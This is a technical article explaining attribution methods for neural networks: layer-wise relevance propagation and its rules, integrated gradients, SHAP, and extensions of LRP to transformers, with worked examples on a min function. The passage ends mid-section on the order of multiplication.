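# Attribution methods for neural networks: layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and SHAP, and the limits of their cost and scope

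## What attribution means and why the gradient is not enough

Attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each input a number for its share of that output. The inputs might be the pixels of a photograph that the network labels as a cat, or facts such as age and potassium level that it uses to estimate a patient's risk of death. Some methods also give numbers to the units inside the network. The three best-known methods are layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

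Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP so that human experts could check an image classifier's decisions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both use older mathematics from economics. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley derived a formula for dividing the earnings of a cooperative game among its players, and SHAP applies it with input features as the players. Integrated gradients matches a 1974 method by Robert Aumann and Shapley, which economists use to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. People use attributions to debug networks, to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a prediction,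 and to extract rules for simpler systems. Medical researchers use them heavily. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 75 studies of models for sepsis patients and found that 64 reported some form of explanation. In *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a systematic review of 44 journal articles on prediction, SHAP was the most frequent technique.

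### Networks and gradients

A neural network consists of simple units, the neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron holds a number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. One of the most common activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

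ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron is "on" when its weighted sum is positive, and its activation then equals that sum. Otherwise it is "off" and its activation is zero. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score for each class, called a logit, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

A forward pass computes the output from the input, layer by layer. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. A backward pass finds the gradients for all inputs at once by multiplying slopes together from the output back to the input, following the chain rule. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and slope 0 when it is off, so no gradient passes back through a neuron that is off. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024), like many introductions to neural networks, presents the backward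 pass as part of training, where it gives the gradient of the network's error with respect to the weights. Attribution methods instead hold the weights fixed and measure how much each input contributes to the output.

### Baselines, completeness and local explanation

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing present". They do so because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. Networks can rarely leave an input blank, so the user has to choose a value to represent absence. For photographs this is often a black image. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used the average frequency of each letter in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They present DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that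 compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a baseline, and advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

Write F for the function that the network computes, x for the input, x′ for the baseline, and a1, …, an for the attributions of the n inputs. An attribution has completeness if

a1 + a2 + … + an = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. The LRP literature calls this property conservation, and the SHAP literature calls it local accuracy or efficiency. It matters most when somebody uses the score as a quantity. If a model sets one customer's insurance premium 300 dollars above the baseline premium, a complete attribution accounts for all 300 dollars. The methods differ in their starting points. LRP in its original form divides up the output itself, which is equivalent when the output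 at the baseline is zero, and SHAP usually starts from the model's average output.

Completeness is also a reason to explain the logit rather than the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a logit equal to x1 + x2, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, where the probability is 0.5. If x1 is 50 and x2 is 0, the probability rises to almost 1, and x1 receives the whole increase of about 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability rises by about the same amount, but each input receives only about 0.25. The attribution of x1 has halved even though x1 now adds twice as much to the logit. A drawback of using logits is that an input can receive attribution for raising every class's logit equally, which doesn't change the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest correcting for this by subtracting an input's average attribution across all classes.

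An attribution of this kind is a local explanation and concerns the model's output at one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs, or over a whole population of them. Practitioners use the same tools for both. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites a study of 52,554 intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections that used SHAP to identify gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium levels as the most influential predictors. This result describes the model's behavior across a population, and a different predictor might have the largest attribution for any single patient.

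### Where the gradient fails

Attribution is easy for a linear model. If F(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b, the attribution of each input is its weight times its difference from the baseline, and the attributions add up exactly to the change in output from the baseline. Because the weights are also the gradients, a natural first guess for a neural network is gradient times input (strictly, gradient times the difference from the baseline), which takes a single backward pass.

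The guess breaks down where the function goes flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Compare an input of 2 with a baseline of 0. At the baseline the ReLU's activation is 1, so f(0) = 0. As x rises, the activation falls until it reaches zero at x = 1, and f stays at 1 from there on. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and x must have caused the whole increase because nothing else changed. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times input is also zero.

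This problem is called saturation, and it can occur even where the function is not perfectly flat. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by about 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only about 0.034. An attribution based on that gradient would miss nearly all of the input's effect. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early paper on DeepLIFT, had warned that gradients can mislead wherever the local gradient is zero.

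Gradients can also overstate an effect. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0 below x = 10, where gradient times input is also 0. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the slope has jumped to 1, so gradient times input is 10.01. The remaining −10 comes from the bias, which is not an input.

Experiments by Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that how much saturation and thresholds matter in trained networks depends on the task. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits and used several methods to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase in order to turn one digit into another. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, which suggests that saturation and thresholds were not a common problem there. In another, networks had to detect short patterns in simulated DNA. Gradient times input jumped suddenly once a pattern match passed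 a certain strength and hardly distinguished between stronger matches, so weak matches could receive far too much credit.

The gradient is not enough because it measures the effect of a tiny change to the current input, while an attribution is supposed to account for the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline. For a curved or kinked function, the two can differ greatly.

### One function, two networks

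The function min(x1, x2), which returns the smaller of two numbers, is simple enough to work through by hand, yet attribution methods give different results for it. Sundararajan and colleagues use the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide between x1 and x2.

At least two small networks compute this function when the inputs are zero or positive:

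- Network A: ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Network B: ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

Network A starts from x1 and subtracts the excess of x1 over x2, if there is any. Network B does the same starting from x2. Each has two hidden neurons, which feed the output with weights +1 and −1. A forward pass at (1, 3) gives:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
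| Network B | ReLU(3) = 3 | ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

Networks A and B give the same outputs for inputs of zero or more, but they compute them differently. Their outputs differ for negative inputs, so the examples don't use any. In network A, the second neuron is off and x2 seems to play no part. In network B, both neurons are on, and a large positive activation partly cancels a large negative one. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that an attribution method should give identical results for networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. We can test whether a method has this property by applying it to networks A and B.

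Gradients pass this check. In network A, only the first neuron is on, and it gives a gradient of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In network B, x1 reaches the output through two negative weights, which multiply to 1, while the two routes from x2 contribute +1 and −1 and cancel, so the gradients are again 1 and 0. But setting x2 to 0 would also drop the output to 0, which is hard to reconcile with a gradient of 0 for x2.

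### Why sharing credit needs a rule

An obvious alternative is leave-one-out, which measures how the output changes when each input in turn is set to its baseline value, keeping the rest unchanged. Researchers have used versions of it for years, covering patches of an image or introducing virtual mutations into a DNA sequence. It is appealing because it measures a real change in the output and does not rely on slopes.

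At (1, 3), the output of min(x1, x2) is 1. Removing x1 gives min(0, 3) = 0, and removing x2 gives min(1, 0) = 0. The output falls by 1 in each case, so each input scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the output.

Both scores are correct. The output needs both inputs, so removing either one reduces it to 0, and leave-one-out counts the same unit twice. Adding each input alone to the baseline gives both a score of 0 instead, because min(1, 0) = 0 for x1 and min(0, 3) = 0 for x2. The output rises to 1 only when the second input is added, whichever that is.

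Leave-one-out can also understate the inputs' contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with x1 + x2 and levels off once the sum reaches 1. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), resetting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to produce it. Both inputs therefore score 0, and the gradient at that point is also zero.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. For the min function, attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (5, −4) all add up to 1. Bach and colleagues show that even for a linear model, a bad split can have the right total. Suppose a score of 2 is the sum of two terms, +3 and −1. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the terms' absolute values gives 1.5 and 0.5. The total is correct, but the input that lowered the score has a positive attribution.

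The choice of baseline can determine on its own how credit is divided between the inputs. Suppose the baseline for the min example were (1, 0) instead of (0, 0). The output there is still 0, but only x2 now differs, so it is natural to give x2 the whole unit. With a baseline of (0, 3), the whole unit goes to x1 for the same reason. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point with the product of two inputs, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

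When several inputs differ from the baseline at once, a further rule is needed to divide the credit among them, and LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP each provide one. LRP starts at the output and divides each neuron's credit among the neurons that feed it. Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients along the way. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and averages each one's effect over all possible orders. On the min function, integrated gradients gives the whole unit to x1, while SHAP gives half to each input. LRP's answer can depend on the variant used and on whether network A or network B computes the function.

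## How layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers

LRP first gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its output value, usually the logit of one class. A backward pass then divides this relevance among the neurons of each layer in turn, ending at the inputs.

Bach and colleagues did not define LRP as one particular algorithm. They set out constraints, and any procedure that satisfies them counts as LRP. The main constraint is conservation from layer to layer:

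f(x) = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation conserves relevance at each neuron. Relevance moves down the network's connections in portions called messages. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above, and the messages it sends to the layer below must add up to the same amount. If this holds for every neuron, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

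A rule can conserve relevance without giving a meaningful explanation. Bach and colleagues describe a rule that divides a linear classifier's score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. This conserves relevance, but it gives every input the same sign as the score, so if the classifier finds a cat in a photograph, no pixel can count against the cat. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) adds two cruder cases, one that spreads the output evenly over all the pixels and one that gives all of it to the first pixel. Both conserve relevance, but neither depends on how the network used the pixels.

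For the linear classifier, Bach and colleagues prefer to give each input its own term plus an equal share of the bias. For networks, they want the messages to follow the forward pass, so that a neuron that contributed more to an activation above it receives a larger share of the relevance. This requirement does not determine the exact shares.

### The propagation rules

Write hᵢ for the activation of neuron i (or the value of input i), wᵢⱼ for its weight to neuron j in the next layer, and bⱼ for the bias of neuron j. In the forward pass, neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = hᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, and the sum of all the contributions and the bias is zⱼ. The basic rule divides the relevance Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions. The message from j to i is

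mᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a neuron receives contributions of +4 and −1 and has a bias of +1, so the sum is 4, and suppose its relevance is also 4. The messages are then 4 and −1, which add up to 3, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. In general, the bias absorbs Rⱼ × bⱼ/zⱼ. If this amount is negative, the messages add up to more than the neuron's relevance. In a network with biases, relevance is conserved exactly only if the biases count as recipients.

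Some users prefer to return the bias's share to the neurons below. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, and added an equal part of the bias to each contribution. In the example above, the contributions and the messages both become 4.5 and −0.5. The messages again add up to the correct total, but a neuron with an activation of zero now receives relevance too.

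The basic rule has a second difficulty when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If they are 100 and −99.9, the sum is only 0.1, and the rule multiplies the neuron's relevance by 1,000 for one message and by −999 for the other. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε, the stabiliser, to the size of the denominator:

mᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ if zⱼ is zero or positive, and zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) × Rⱼ if it is negative

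Adding the stabiliser ε to the denominator shrinks every message by the factor |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε), and the stabiliser absorbs the rest. The share absorbed is largest where |zⱼ| is small, which happens when the contributions are "weak or contradictory" (*Robust Explainability*, 2021). A very large ε absorbs almost all the relevance.

Bach and colleagues also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which needs no stabiliser because it never lets positive and negative contributions cancel. It adds up the positive ones (zⱼ⁺) and the negative ones (zⱼ⁻) separately, putting the bias with whichever group matches its sign:

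mᵢⱼ = (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

This is the notation of later papers, where α − β = 1. The original paper has a plus sign between the two terms and α + β = 1, so its β has the opposite sign. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributions together receive twice the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones together receive −1 times it. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions receive nothing.

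For the neuron with a relevance of 4, the rules give:

| Rule | Input contributing +4 | Input contributing −1 | Bias of +1 | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | −1 | 1 | – |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 6.4 | −4 | 1.6 | – |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | – |

Each row adds up to 4, yet the relevance of the second input ranges from −4 to 0.

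### The first experiments

Bach and colleagues tried these rules on networks that recognise handwritten digits and on a ready-made network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and displayed the relevances as heat maps over the image. For a handwritten 4, the blank space at the top was strong evidence for "4" and against "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there. They also inverted pixels in order of relevance. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they started with the most relevant pixels and slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. When they took images of a 3 and inverted the pixels that counted against "8", the network classified some of them as 8.

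The results on photographs were less clear. A rooster's comb and a tabby cat's fur had high relevance, but so did the road under the cat, which was similar to the fur in color and texture. Setting ε = 0.01 in the rule gave fine-grained heat maps with the most negative relevance, while ε = 100 gave coarser, more positive ones. Bach and colleagues offered an explanation for this difference but said they had checked it on only a small number of images. They also described their rules as heuristic and left open whether making the messages proportional to the contributions could be justified analytically.

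### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues proposed such a justification later the same year. Their starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near some point from its value and its gradients there. They choose a root point, meaning an input x̃ at which the function is zero, and define the relevance of each input as

Rᵢ = (gradient with respect to input i at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

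The root point serves as a baseline, ideally an image much like the original but without the object that the network detected. Finding a root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, and the nearest one may look identical to the original image. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore applies the expansion to one neuron at a time, where root points are easy to find, and passes the results down layer by layer.

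Different root points lead to different propagation rules. Take the second neuron of network B, ReLU(x2 − x1), at the input (1, 3), and suppose its relevance equals its activation of 2. Its gradients are −1 for x1 and +1 for x2, and its weighted sum is zero wherever x1 = x2:

| Root point | Resulting rule | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), everything set to zero | Basic rule | −1 | 3 |
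| (2, 2), the nearest root | w² rule: shares proportional to squared weights | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), x1 kept and x2 reduced | Alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 2 |

Montavon and colleagues recommend the last of these for hidden layers. It leaves inputs with negative weights unchanged and scales down the others until the neuron's output reaches zero, so every input stays non-negative, as ReLU activations must be. They prove that the rule conserves relevance and never makes it negative if no bias is positive. For deep networks, they must also assume that a hidden neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a constant, because its true dependence on the layers above is too complicated to expand.

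Non-negative relevance is a strong assumption because it means nothing in the image counts against the prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues found in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the assumption did not hold in their image and text tasks, where removing some inputs raised the score.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, disputed the theory itself. They proved that if the root points stay the same under small changes in a layer's activations, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the root points may vary with the activations, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. The expansion is also valid only when the root point and the input lie in the same linear region of the network, and they found many cases in a small test network where this condition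 failed. The theory shows what each rule implicitly compares a neuron with, but it can't show that one comparison is the correct one.

### Why the rule changes with depth

Few people use one rule throughout a network. LRP's developers acknowledged in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

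A common solution is to combine rules. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of methods for geoscience, describes a combination that Kohlbrenner and colleagues had suggested as best practice for image networks in 2020. This combination applies the basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below them, which scan the image for local patterns. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which used LRP to debug image classifiers, applied the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule (which strengthens positive weights but keeps the negative ones) in the middle, and a pixel-specific rule near the input.

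Each rule's weaknesses explain this arrangement. The basic rule preserves evidence against a class, but over many layers it becomes as noisy as the gradient. Rules that keep only positive contributions give smoother heat maps, but those maps depend little on the class being explained. Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the repeated multiplication of matrices with no negative entries. After enough layers the product is close to one fixed pattern times a single number, so explaining "dog" instead of "cat" changes little except the overall brightness of the map. Using the basic or epsilon rule near the output, before the smoother rules, retains the difference between classes.

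Pixels need their own rule because they can be negative, unlike ReLU activations, and because a pixel with the value zero would otherwise receive no relevance even when its darkness matters. Montavon and colleagues derived a rule that measures a pixel from its lowest possible value if its weight is positive, and from its highest if its weight is negative. Layers that multiply activations together, such as the attention layers of transformers, require further rules.

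### The min function, step by step

Networks A and B, the two versions of min(x1, x2), have no biases, and both output 1 at (1, 3).

Network A is ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Under the basic rule:

1. The output neuron has a relevance of 1. The hidden neurons' activations are 1 and 0, so they contribute +1 and 0 to the output and receive relevances of 1 and 0.
2. The first hidden neuron's only input is x1, which receives the whole 1. The second has no relevance to pass on.
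3. The result is (1, 0).

Network B is ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1). Under the basic rule:

1. The hidden neurons' activations are 3 and 2, so they contribute +3 and −2 to an output of 1. Their relevances are 3/1 × 1 = 3 and −2/1 × 1 = −2.
2. The first hidden neuron's only input is x2, which receives 3.
3. The second hidden neuron gets +3 from x2 and −1 from x1, a sum of 2. It therefore sends 3/2 × (−2) = −3 to x2 and −1/2 × (−2) = +1 to x1.
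4. In total x1 has 1 and x2 has 3 − 3 = 0. The result is again (1, 0).

With α = 1 and β = 0, the result for network A is still (1, 0). The first hidden neuron makes the only positive contribution to the output, so it receives the full relevance of 1 and passes it to x1.

In network B, the first hidden neuron is also the only one with a positive contribution, +3. It receives 3/3 × 1 = 1, and the second receives nothing. But here the first neuron's only input is x2, so the result is (0, 1), and all the credit has moved from x1 to x2.

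| | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, basic rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, basic rule | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference between A and B for negative inputs does not explain this. If each input first passed through a ReLU, the two networks would agree everywhere, and all four results would stay the same.

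### When the basic rule is gradient times input

The basic rule's (1, 0) is also what gradient times input gives, since the gradients are 1 and 0 in both networks. *Not Just a Black Box* contains a proof that this is no coincidence. Suppose the relevance of every neuron j in some layer is its activation times gⱼ, the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. One layer down, the basic rule gives

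Rᵢ = Σⱼ (hᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × hⱼgⱼ = hᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (hⱼ / zⱼ) × gⱼ

For a ReLU, hⱼ / zⱼ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, which equals its slope. The sum is therefore the chain rule, and Rᵢ is again activation times gradient. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives gradient times input.

The proof requires that every layer use the basic rule, that the denominators include the biases and that the stabiliser be negligible. It also shows that near-cancellation is harmless in this case. A neuron with contributions of 100 and −99.9 has an activation of 0.1, so its relevance contains a factor of 0.1 that offsets the division by 0.1. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence in a different way.

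Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. Whatever the function, the basic rule amounts to a backward pass that replaces each neuron's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, this ratio is the average slope between zero and the neuron's input, which is a reasonable substitute. The sigmoid is also S-shaped but outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so at an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. In their experiments with sigmoid networks, LRP with the epsilon rule concentrated relevance on a few inputs and failed to give meaningful attributions.

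In ReLU networks, LRP with the basic rule therefore has the same saturation problem as the gradient. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU is off, so the output's bias receives all the relevance, which is 1, and x receives 0. Redistributing the bias's share to the inputs, as Arras and colleagues do, would give x the full relevance of 1, because x is the only input. The example shows that the basic rule does not avoid saturation, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as doing so by using a baseline.

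Following *Not Just a Black Box*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) describe LRP in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* as equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation fixed at zero. In a network without biases, an all-zero input produces these activations. With biases it generally doesn't, so LRP may compare the network's activations with a set that no input produces.

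### Implementation invariance and the case for LRP

Because gradients depend only on the function a network computes, the basic rule is implementation invariant in ReLU networks under the same conditions. Changing the conditions can break this invariance. For example, with ε = 1, network A gives (0.25, 0) and network B gives about (0.33, 0.13).

The treatment of biases also matters, as Sundararajan and colleagues' own counterexample shows. They compare two networks that compute the same function for all inputs:

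- Network C: ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- Network D: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

They report that LRP gives different attributions for networks C and D at (3, 1), where both output 1. Under the basic rule, the attributions differ only if the denominators leave out the biases, in which case C gives (1.5, −0.5) and D gives (2, −1). If the denominators include the biases, both networks give (3, −1), and the bias accounts for the remaining −1.

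The alpha-beta rule breaks implementation invariance even without biases or stabilisers. Network B computes 1 as 3 − 2, and the two hidden neurons' effects on x2 cancel only if the backward pass includes both. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule drops the −2, so the effects don't cancel. A network's weights determine how it splits a function into positive and negative parts, and many splits give the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues explain more broadly that LRP replaces gradients with ratios over large steps, and that the chain rule does not generally hold for such ratios.

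They consider this a fundamental weakness. They take attribution to mean assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, a definition that includes nothing about how the network is built. Training might also produce either network A or network B, depending on its random starting weights. A user who gets the same predictions from both would have no reason to expect x1 to be decisive in one and irrelevant in the other.

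LRP's defenders reply that the method is meant to explain the computation as well as the function. Networks A and B reach the answer differently, so explanations of how they reach it should differ too. Bach and colleagues wanted relevance messages to reflect the messages of the forward pass. Montavon and colleagues distinguish "functional" approaches, which disregard a network's structure, from message-passing approaches, and try to reconcile the two. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by LRP's developers, likewise presents the use of the layered structure as part of the method.

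This is a good argument for the relevance of hidden neurons. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 1 and 0 in network A but 3 and −2 in network B, and the larger values correctly reflect that B subtracts one large quantity from another. Anyone who wants to repair or remove particular neurons needs that information.

This argument is a weaker defense of the (0, 1) that the alpha-beta rule gives for the inputs of network B. Lowering x1 to 0 would reduce the output to 0, while raising x2 above 3 would change nothing, yet the rule gives x2 all the credit. It does so by ignoring the subtraction, which is half of what network B does, so the result doesn't describe the computation faithfully either. The argument is also hard to reconcile with how Montavon and colleagues judged their own heat maps. CaffeNet and GoogleNet produced similar ones for the same photographs, and they counted it in the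 method's favor that the choice of architecture made so little difference.

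## Relevance propagation in transformers

The LRP rules described so far apply to neurons that add up activations multiplied by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another, so LRP needs more rules to explain them.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Image transformers do the same with square patches of a picture. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer computes three vectors from every token, called its query, key and value, and then updates a token in three steps:

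1. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every token, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score for each token.
2. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The weight of token i is e^(scoreᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all tokens.
3. It adds up the values of all the tokens, each multiplied by its attention weight.

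Transformers have normalisation layers as well as attention layers. These subtract the mean from a token's vector and divide the result by its standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a stable range.

### Why the older rules break down

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found in *XAI for Transformers* that gradient times input, which matches LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks, fails to conserve relevance at two points in transformer layers.

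Attention layers are a problem for relevance propagation because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If an output is a × b, its gradient is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. Gradient times input therefore assigns ab to each factor, for a total of 2ab, which is twice the output. The attention weights also come from a softmax, where every output depends on every score. If all N scores are zero, each weight is still 1/N, so gradient times input assigns no relevance to the scores even though the softmax output is nonzero.

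Normalisation causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Doubling every number in a vector barely changes the normalised result, so the positive and negative attributions almost cancel. Ali and colleagues show that the share of relevance left after the layer is ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, about a millionth of the relevance remains. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the gradient times input attributions were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have added up to.

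### CP-LRP: holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues' solution, now known as CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants during the backward pass. An attention layer then becomes a linear layer with the values as its inputs and the attention weights as its weights, so the basic rule applies.

Suppose a token attends to two others with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and −4. The output is 3 − 1 = 2. If its relevance is also 2, the two values receive 3 and −1. The attention weights and the queries and keys that produced them receive nothing. In practice, a programmer marks the attention weights and the standard deviations in layer normalization as constants and computes gradient times input, which takes no longer than ordinary gradient times input.

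Most of the improvement in Ali and colleagues' tests comes from the change to normalisation. In one test, they started from a blank text, inserted the tokens from most to least relevant, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A higher average probability is better. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Holding only the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding only the standard deviations constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. On the longer reviews in IMDB, holding only the attention weights constant lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911, while doing both raised it to 0.939.

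### AttnLRP: sharing credit with the attention weights

CP-LRP can show what information a token received but not why the layer attended to its source, because queries and keys always get zero relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced rules that include them. The backward pass through an attention layer has three steps:

1. It divides the output's relevance among the products of weights and values, using the epsilon rule. Each product then gives half of its share to the weight and half to the value.
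2. It passes the weights' relevance through the softmax to the scores. With sᵢ for attention weight i and R for relevance, the rule is R(scoreᵢ) = scoreᵢ × (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × total relevance of the weights).
3. It divides each score's relevance among the products of query and key entries, and again gives half to each factor.

In the example above, the values now receive relevance of 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights. Scores of 1.1 and 0 would produce the example's weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first score receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1), or about 0.8, and the second receives 0. The weights' relevance totalled 1, so about 0.2 is missing. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias in the softmax, because the function gives a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language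 Models*, point out that the softmax rule is equivalent to gradient times input for that layer.

Some earlier versions of LRP for transformers forced the softmax to conserve relevance. This can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step of the backward pass then divides by a number close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues compared LRP variants on a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. Relevances stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but reached about ±10^15 with two rules that enforced conservation, and the heat maps from those two rules looked like random noise.

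AttnLRP keeps CP-LRP's solution for normalisation layers. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on image and language models. For the first three columns below, they replaced tokens or image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. The last two columns give the share of questions for which the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in the text.

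| Method | ViT-B-16, images | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

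Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together, and the version in the table also weights them by their gradients. AttnLRP scored best in every column, though it tied for first in the last one. Its lead on images has little to do with attention, because it used the gamma rule there, and when Achtibat and colleagues gave CP-LRP the same rule, CP-LRP's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP's advantage on language is clearer, especially for Mixtral, which has additional softmax and multiplication steps outside its attention layers. The question-answering scores are weaker evidence because they rest on the assumption that a model relies only on the words of the correct answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't entirely accurate.

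### The order of multiplication

The equal split has a flaw when there are three or more factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers the function x1 × x2 × x3 with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. A network can compute this product in two ways.

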